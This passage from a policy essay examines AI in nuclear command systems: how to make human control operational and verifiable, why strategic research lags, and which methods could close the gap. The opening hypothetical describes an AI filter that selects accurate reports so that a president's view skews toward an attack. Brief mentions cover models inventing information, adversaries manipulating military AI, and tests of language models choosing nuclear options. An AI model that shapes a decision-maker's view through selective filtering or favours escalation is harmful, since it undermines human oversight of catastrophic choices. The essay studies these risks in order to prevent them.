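The third country's president might have three hours and still be less able to judge. Suppose 200 intelligence reports arrive, of which 10 suggest an attack and 190 describe normal activity. The AI selects 12 for the president, including all 10 that suggest an attack. Every report is accurate, but the share suggesting an attack has risen from 5 per cent of those that arrived to 83 per cent of those the president sees. The president can ask questions and refuse to launch, but has no obvious reason to ask about the other 188 reports. The president could be misled in this way even without automation bias, which would make the problem worse.

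The third case is the most relevant to current practice. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the commander of STRATCOM as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret large streams of data. This shows that the command responsible for American nuclear forces relies on AI for analysis, which the promise about launch decisions does not cover. The quote does not establish that AI filters what the president sees in a nuclear crisis.

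The 2022 wording could cover the second and third cases, since recommending a strike and selecting intelligence both help to inform a decision, but only if governments agreed that these actions were "critical" and said what controlling them meant. The 2025 resolution applies to nuclear command systems as a whole, but might not cover an AI filter in an ordinary intelligence system. Shanahan warns that leaders may not know that AI in such a system has shaped their view of events.

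States have described human control in more detail in talks on conventional autonomous weapons. According to a 2024 UN report, they consider it necessary for a weapon's operators to have enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and to be able to use their own judgement, limit what the weapon attacks and for how long, change its mission, and switch it off. In the second case, this would mean giving the president the sensor evidence and enough time to question it. In the third, someone would have to be able to change the filter's settings and examine what it discarded.

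Some governments would resist applying these standards to conventional weapons. The United States promised in its 2022 nuclear policy to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear weapons, but it requires only that conventional autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". That difference makes sense except when a conventional weapon attacks a command post that also serves nuclear forces, because the strike could start a nuclear crisis even though only the lower standard would apply to it.

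### How could governments make control operational?

As a modest first step, American leaders could require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support options for nuclear operations, as Shanahan proposes. He also wants senior military and intelligence leaders to commission studies of how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions. Auditors with security clearances could check the disclosures by tracing each claim in a sample of finished assessments back to its source. The president would then at least know that AI had filtered the information, although disclosure would not correct a bad filter.

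The Federation of American Scientists goes further and proposes a common American framework for assessing the risks of AI in nuclear command and in stockpile stewardship, the work of keeping old warheads safe and reliable. STRATCOM, the research agency DARPA, the National Nuclear Security Administration and two Pentagon policy offices would write the framework. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it with STRATCOM.

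The tests would measure how often a model invents information when given realistic data, whether its operators rely on it too much, and how the model and its operators respond to simulated attacks. A warning tool would face stricter oversight than a model of an ageing warhead. DARPA and the digital office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves military requirements for American nuclear forces, so that someone who knew about AI took part in those decisions.

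This proposal would make parts of human control measurable. Its weak point is independence, because STRATCOM would help write the standard and then help apply it to systems it needs for its own mission. The results would probably remain secret. Congress could ask reviewers from outside the chain of command to repeat some of the tests.

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams defines fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews meant to make nuclear systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. She wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct one that takes AI into account. Su and colleagues point to an American review that began in 2022 as a model, and suggest that future reviews examine technical failures in AI models and threats to information security.

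Williams argues that AI may invalidate assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Reviewers would therefore first have to find out where AI is used, including in supporting systems that nobody classifies as nuclear. They could then trace a false report through the network and see who, if anyone, could stop it.

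A government could check the work by giving the reviewers full access and requiring a written answer to each recommendation. It could also publish how many recommendations it accepted, which would not reveal any weakness. The interval between reviews would matter more than it did for older hardware. If engineers updated a tool every month and reviewers returned every five years, about 60 versions would enter service between reviews, so major updates would need smaller reviews of their own.

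Su and colleagues also suggest that nuclear-armed states start by telling each other which features of military AI they find most destabilising, perhaps through a UN study that asks governments for their views. Regulators in each country could set higher standards for AI in nuclear systems, borrowing the idea of risk categories from the European Union's AI Act. Contractors could also build in a way to shut a system down, though for a warning tool this would be safe only if staff could still work without it.

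Their most specific proposal is an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which they believe no state yet operates. The ban might have to cover every autonomous vehicle able to carry a nuclear weapon, because a state could otherwise evade it by calling the vehicle conventional. This broader ban would be harder to evade, but it would also deprive armed forces of drones they want for conventional missions.

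Rules about behaviour would be easier to monitor. Su and colleagues cite the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. A modern version might require underwater drones to keep a minimum distance from missile submarines. A navy that detected a drone too close to its submarine would know of the violation whatever software the drone was running, though it might have to reveal the submarine's position to complain. Hotlines for incidents involving AI would be simpler still. India and Pakistan, for example, could set one up and make regular calls to check that it worked.

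The Arms Control Association's article *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) also favours cooperation, and argues that security agreements between states must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. A state can improve its own system through a fail-safe review without such an agreement, but the review cannot stop a rival's drone from following that state's submarines.

### What if nobody can verify the promises?

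Verification is the hardest problem. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a person has to approve a launch. No government is likely to let a rival inspect the software that handles its missile warnings, because the rival might learn how to deceive it. Even a complete inspection could be out of date the next day if engineers installed a different version.

This is a strong objection to any agreement that depends on knowing what is inside a nuclear command system. It is weaker against rules about behaviour that others can observe. It does not apply to a government's inspections of its own systems, because reviewers with security clearances can examine secret software even if foreign inspectors never will.

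Limits on AI could also deprive states of useful safety tools, which was the main complaint of the Western governments that opposed the UN resolution. A complete ban on AI in nuclear command would rule out software that finds faulty sensors or removes common false alarms, and even the maintenance tool in the fourth case above. None of the proposals described here is that broad. The American framework would require more testing for more dangerous uses, so it might delay a good warning tool but would not forbid it. The harm from that delay would depend on how well the older system works.

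Rivals may also refuse to reciprocate limits on AI, which gives each state less reason to accept them. Su and colleagues expect the search for military advantage, especially the ability to respond at machine speed, to push nuclear-armed states towards more AI.

Many safety measures benefit a state even if its rival does not adopt them. Suppose two rivals each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of launching nuclear weapons by mistake (an invented figure). The combined risk is about 0.2 per cent a year. If one state halves its own risk and the other does nothing, the total falls to about 0.15 per cent. The first state is safer because its own mistaken launch would probably bring retaliation, and it does not have to trust or inspect the second to gain this benefit.

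This argument does not apply to every limit. A state that stopped using AI to track enemy submarines would give up a military advantage while its own submarines remained exposed, so it would reasonably want the other side to stop too. Giving leaders more time to decide is also riskier for a country with vulnerable silos than for one with hidden submarines.

Governments can therefore begin with measures that protect them whatever their rivals do. They can keep satellite and radar data on separate displays, label assessments made using AI, let officers see what a filter has removed, and commission fail-safe reviews. They can also write a requirement for human approval into national law and publish it, as the General Assembly asked. A rival could not verify most of these safeguards but would have some reason to believe they were in place, since a government that secretly dropped them would also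 increase its own people's risk of accidental war.

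## Why has strategic analysis lagged behind tactical and operational study?

Governments choosing among these safeguards need to know how military AI affects the risk of nuclear war. Johnson argued in 2021 that researchers had paid less attention to this strategic question than to technical and tactical ones. He was probably right, although he gave no count of studies and several substantial strategic ones already existed. There are many more now, but good evidence is still scarce.

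### Was there a lag in 2021?

A lag could mean that strategic studies are fewer than tactical ones, rest on weaker evidence, or have less influence on policy. Johnson wrote about attention, which is closest in meaning to the number of studies.

Two counts bear on this, though neither was designed to test his claim. Galán, Carrasco and LaTorre (2022), in *Military Applications of Machine Learning*, searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for work up to 2021 that mentioned both "machine learning" and the military. They kept 525 papers. Electrical engineering accounted for 31 per cent and the AI branch of computer science for 23 per cent (a paper can belong to several fields). International relations is not among the 25 fields they list, the smallest of which has 11 papers, so it can have had at most 11, or about 2 per cent.

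The search terms partly explain why this result seems to support Johnson so strongly. Strategists usually write "artificial intelligence" rather than "machine learning". In a footnote, Johnson named five exceptions to the neglect he described, and none has "machine learning" in its title. Also, not all of the 525 papers were tactical. Nineteen were classed under psychiatry, partly because researchers use machine learning to predict post-traumatic stress in soldiers.

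*Scientometric Study of Research on AI & ML Application in Defence Technology* (Pandey, Chakraborty and Khandal, 2024) used broader search terms, including "artificial intelligence", "warfare" and "autonomous weapon", and found 417 papers from 1991 to January 2023. This time the *Journal of Strategic Studies* was among the leading sources, alongside an engineering journal. But the papers came from 260 sources, an average of 1.6 each, so a journal could rank highly with only a handful. Neither search included nuclear weapons among its terms. A proper test would collect everything on AI and nuclear risk, including think-tank reports, and have two readers independently sort each item by level of war.

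The history of the literature counts more heavily against Johnson's claim. In April 2018 Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn published a paper on AI and the risk of nuclear war for RAND, an American research institute. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites Geist and Lohn for the argument that an adversary could subvert military decisions by manipulating the AI involved in them. SIPRI published a volume on AI and strategic stability in May 2019. That December, *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) examined automation in nuclear warning and command, in delivery vehicles, and in systems with no nuclear role. Six months later, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) included a chapter on the good and bad effects of AI on stability and another on reducing the bad ones.

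Johnson cited the 2020 report as evidence that armed forces were adopting AI, but he did not list it among his exceptions. Michael Horowitz wrote or co-wrote two of the five exceptions, and another was Johnson's own 2021 book. Johnson's later paper (2025) for HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, cites both the RAND paper and SIPRI's 2019 volume.

Johnson's best defence is that most of this work was strategic but not very theoretical. The 2020 report describes military programmes, sets out possible effects and proposes remedies. Johnson instead used Posen's theory to ask which established ideas about escalation still hold, which fewer people were doing. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review of *AI and the Bomb*, called the book the first comprehensive effort to understand what AI means for strategic stability. "First" is generous after the 2020 report, but it fairly describes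 the book's theoretical ambition.

The literature has grown quickly since then. By September 2024, SIPRI (2024) referred to earlier research on many ways AI might affect warning, command, delivery systems and conventional forces. The European Leadership Network has reviewed the British debate separately. In *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz divided the debate about automating nuclear weapons into optimists and pessimists, though they found very few scholars in favour of automating the weapons' use. Zatsepina's article on deterrence, Payne's tournament and the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues all appeared in the first eight months of 2026. Strategic studies are no longer scarce, but the ratio of strategic to technical research may not have changed much, because technical research has been growing too. Pandey and colleagues report a sharp rise after 2017.

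The gap in quality is clearer. Engineers can test an image classifier by counting the launchers it misses, but there is no comparable way to measure how many wars AI has caused or prevented. Zatsepina repeats Johnson's 2020 warning that there is little empirical data on how AI would affect deterrence or escalation in a real nuclear crisis, and adds that much of the discussion remains conceptual. This partly reverses the 2021 complaint, because the strategic side now has a fair amount of theory but little evidence to test it against.

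Strategic analysis has had a mixed influence on policy. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) found in March 2025 that no governance framework dealt only with AI and nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes a Washington workshop held in February 2025, whose 30 specialists knew of no American guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to put AI into NC3. Conventional autonomous weapons already had an American policy and a UN forum. The pledges on human control and the General Assembly's resolution of December 2025 do address a danger that strategists had been describing for years, but nobody has shown that their research led to the pledges.

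### Three different complaints

People who say that research has neglected AI and nuclear risk can mean different things. Johnson meant that there was too little theory compared with technical study. In June 2025, SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* used the phrase "relatively underexplored" for the ways military AI, even outside nuclear systems, could influence escalation. In 2026 Wan, writing for the Global Challenges Foundation, objected that work on nuclear weapons and new technologies had been "narrowly focused", notably on AI inside NC3. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, scholars might have an excellent theory of automated launch and still know little about how a conventional targeting tool would affect a crisis.

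Johnson's complaint has weakened the most. In January 2026, Zatsepina still called the discussion of AI in nuclear deterrence "relatively neglected", but one sentence in the same paragraph cites nine works on how AI complicates nuclear decisions.

SIPRI's complaint is the best supported, although earlier work did address non-nuclear systems. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* covered them in 2019, and they were the main concern of Johnson's 2021 article, which SIPRI cites. SIPRI asks for detailed studies of how particular applications would affect particular crises. Most of the recent growth in research has been on other questions. Schwartz and Horowitz study automated launch, Zatsepina writes about AI in nuclear decisions, and Payne tests whether language models choose nuclear options, as do Jensen and colleagues. None of them examines how an adversary would interpret the use of a conventional targeting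 tool as a crisis develops. Johnson's fictional wars over Taiwan come closer, but he chose the outcomes himself.

Wan is right about diplomacy, as the General Assembly's focus on nuclear command systems shows. He adds that the officials who discuss nuclear weapons, cyber operations and outer space work in separate groups that have little contact with each other. His complaint is less fair to scholars, since the studies of 2019 to 2021 all dealt with conventional forces as well. It is also not independent of SIPRI's complaint, because Wan directs the SIPRI programme where one of the June 2025 paper's two authors works.

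### What might explain the lag?

Most explanations start from a documented fact, but the step from that fact to a lag in strategic study is usually an inference.

Secrecy, the most obvious explanation for the lag, helps to explain the poor evidence but not a shortage of theory. Zatsepina writes that the known nuclear close calls may be only a fraction of the total, and that secrecy and missing data make it hard to learn what restrains leaders. Secrecy also hampers technical research. Galán and colleagues had no access to specialised military libraries, and Pandey and colleagues suggest that secrecy is a major reason why under 15 per cent of the papers in their sample have authors from more than one country. Theory is less affected, since an argument like Snyder's stability-instability paradox contains no classified data. The participants in the Washington workshop thought that people outside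 government could do useful conceptual work, without access to secrets, on how to give leaders more time to decide.

Researchers also have no nuclear wars to study, so they cannot compare wars in which AI led to nuclear use with wars in which it did not. But Cold War strategists had no such cases either, and they produced the richest body of thought in strategic studies, according to an article for the Modern War Institute. If anything, the lack of cases pushed them towards theory.

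Tactical systems, by contrast, can go through trials, and armed forces buy them. This is probably the best explanation for the number of technical papers. In the count by Galán and colleagues, the US Army is among the most prolific organisations, so at least one large buyer of military technology is also a leading producer of the research. The same study reports that South Korea's defence ministry wanted AI because it had more information to process and fewer analysts to do it. Strategic research has funders too. The Carnegie Corporation of New York funded SIPRI's June 2025 paper, and the Future of Life Institute funded the Washington workshop. These grants are probably small beside defence research budgets, but none of these sources compares the two, so this explanation for the number of technical papers remains an inference.

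Boulanin (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, observed that discussion of AI and war had mostly concerned lethal autonomous weapons, in talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention does not deal with nuclear weapons, and Boulanin called this a "major blind spot". Johnson nevertheless proposed it in 2021 as a possible home for rules on AI in nuclear command. This focus can explain why diplomats came late to the subject, but it explains the behaviour of scholars less well, because RAND and SIPRI published their early studies while the talks were going on.

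Another explanation is that nuclear strategists and AI researchers seldom work together. The Federation of American Scientists describes AI in NC3 as poorly understood outside "very narrow communities". *Against racing to AGI* calls nuclear instability an "underrepresented" catastrophic risk of AI, which suggests that people who worry about AI in general have not thought much about it either. But there are counterexamples from before and after Johnson's article. Boulanin and Saalman brought AI experts together with specialists in arms control and nuclear strategy at the workshops behind the 2020 report, and Jensen and colleagues worked across a think tank and an AI company. Pandey and colleagues measured cooperation between countries rather than disciplines. Until someone counts how many papers on AI and nuclear risk have authors from both fields, the only evidence for this explanation is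 testimony.

The last explanation is that technology changes faster than theory, but rapid change does more harm to experiments than to theories. According to the Modern War Institute's article, assessments of how soon superintelligent AI might arrive, and of how it would affect world politics, seem to shift almost monthly. Academic publishing is slow. The data of Pandey and colleagues end in January 2023, and their paper came out 15 months later. The early war games with language models are already dated, but Johnson could still use a framework that Posen published in 1991, because a theory about fear and misjudgement ages slowly. A more serious problem is that theorists may not know which systems to apply such a theory to, which is again partly due to secrecy.

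The most convincing reason there are fewer strategic studies than tactical and operational ones is therefore that tactical tools can be tested and bought. The lack of cases and the secrecy around them better explain why strategic studies have less evidence to draw on.

### Why tactical results do not add up to strategic ones

Even perfect tactical research could not answer the strategic question. Suppose state A buys software that cuts the time between spotting a missile launcher and hitting it from 20 minutes to 10. State B's crews need 15 minutes to set up, fire and drive away. On the test range, a launcher that used to escape is now destroyed, so A's army reasonably calls the software a success.

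The tool's effect on deterrence is a separate matter. A bought it to destroy conventional missiles, but B also has nuclear missiles on similar trucks.

| What B believes about the tool | What B might do | Effect on nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| B has not heard of it | Nothing, until its launchers start to disappear in a war | None at first, then possibly a dangerous shock |
| It works, but only against conventional launchers | Think twice about starting a conventional missile attack | Probably lower |
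| It works against nuclear launchers too | Disperse them in a crisis, or plan to fire on warning | Probably higher |
| It works against nuclear launchers, when in fact it hardly works at all | The same | Probably higher |

The test result is identical in the first three rows, but the consequences differ greatly. In the last row the tool fails, yet the danger is the same as if it had succeeded. Johnson makes this point about efforts to limit the damage from an enemy's nuclear weapons. He thinks inadvertent escalation depends less on how well the attack works than on how the adversary sees it. More trials would measure the ten minutes more precisely but would not show which row applies.

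Tactical gains also don't simply add up when both sides make them. If B buys similar software, A's launchers also become easier to hit. Each army still measures a ten-minute saving in its own tests, but neither has gained an advantage. Both also have ten minutes less to find out whether an approaching attack is what it appears to be.

Performance still matters because it affects what people believe. B's engineers can watch the tool in other wars, and if it fails publicly, it will not frighten anyone for long. But this evidence may take years to emerge, and a crisis could come first.

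### Methods that could narrow the gap

**Formal models** make a theorist write down who knows what, what each side wants and what follows. Johnson's article draws on bargaining theories of war, which scholars such as James Fearon have already put into this form. In a standard version, two states dispute territory worth V, and fighting would cost them C in total. Let a be A's estimate of its own chance of winning, and b be B's estimate of A's chance. No peaceful division satisfies both sides if:

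(a − b) × V > C

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute territory worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. If both think A has a 50 per cent chance of winning, each expects 40 from fighting, so any division that gives A between 40 and 60 is at least as good as war for both. Now A acquires secret military AI and raises its own estimate to 75 per cent. A expects 65 from war, but B still believes the old estimate and will offer no more than 60. They fight because the gap in their estimates is worth 25, which is more than the combined cost of 20. Military software that a rival cannot inspect could therefore cause a war even if both governments calculate correctly from what they know.

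It also shows the method's limits. All the numbers are invented, and there are no past cases from which to estimate them. If the cost of war rises to 1,000 for each side, as it might with nuclear weapons, the two never fight in the model. It leaves out accidents and panic, which students of inadvertent escalation most want to understand. More elaborate models can include them. SIPRI's June 2025 paper cites a game-theory study by E. H. Larsen to support the claim that a state with weaker conventional forces may be more inclined to use nuclear weapons first. Analysts could extend such a model so that B's view of its own weakness depends on its beliefs about A's software.

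**Archival work** is the best way to learn what leaders believed in real crises. A historian could ask whether Soviet leaders' fears for their submarines rose and fell with the US Navy's actual ability to follow them. If the two matched closely, we could learn more about deterrence from engineering tests than the table above suggests. Records such as the papers on the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 also show how officers treated their computers.

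But governments release such papers slowly and selectively. The National Security Archive's account of the 1979 alarm appeared 33 years after the event, and at that pace historians would learn about a 2026 crisis in 2059. Zatsepina cites a 2014 study by Patricia Lewis and colleagues, who examined past incidents and concluded that the risk of inadvertent nuclear use was higher than people had thought. However, the known cases may be unrepresentative. They would understate the danger if governments kept the worst ones secret, and may overstate it if historians seek out close calls. Cold War files also cannot show how an officer responds to a language model.

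Wargames with human players can show this by comparing teams that have an AI tool with teams that do not. Researchers can also watch the players argue, which reveals their reasons as well as their choices. The method suits the work on specific crisis scenarios that SIPRI has called for, because researchers could run the same scenario with a conventional targeting tool whose purpose the other side has to guess.

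The main limit on war games is the number of players. Suppose 10 per cent of teams choose a nuclear option without an AI tool and 20 per cent do with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even this alarming difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 200 teams in each group. With five officers to a team, they would need 2,000 officers, far more than most organisers could assemble. Smaller games are still useful for discovering possibilities that nobody had considered, but their organisers should not report percentages as measurements. Players also know that nobody will die, which may make them bolder than they would be in a real crisis.

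Survey experiments solve the problem of having too few participants, because researchers can put different versions of a scenario to thousands of people. A survey could test the table by telling half the participants that a rival's new tool finds only conventional launchers and the other half that it finds nuclear ones too, then asking what alert level they would order. It could also vary how the information appears on the page. The specialists at the Washington workshop agreed that psychologists need to study how people react to differently framed options, with and without AI analysis.

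But survey respondents are told as fact something that a leader in a crisis would be trying to work out, and they answer in a few minutes of calm. The British surveys on automated nuclear threats also showed that members of parliament and the public can respond differently to nearly the same story. The people whose beliefs matter most are the hardest to recruit, and a sample of British voters cannot stand in for them. Chinese or Pakistani missile officers, for example, are unlikely to answer a foreign academic's questions about when they would disperse their launchers.
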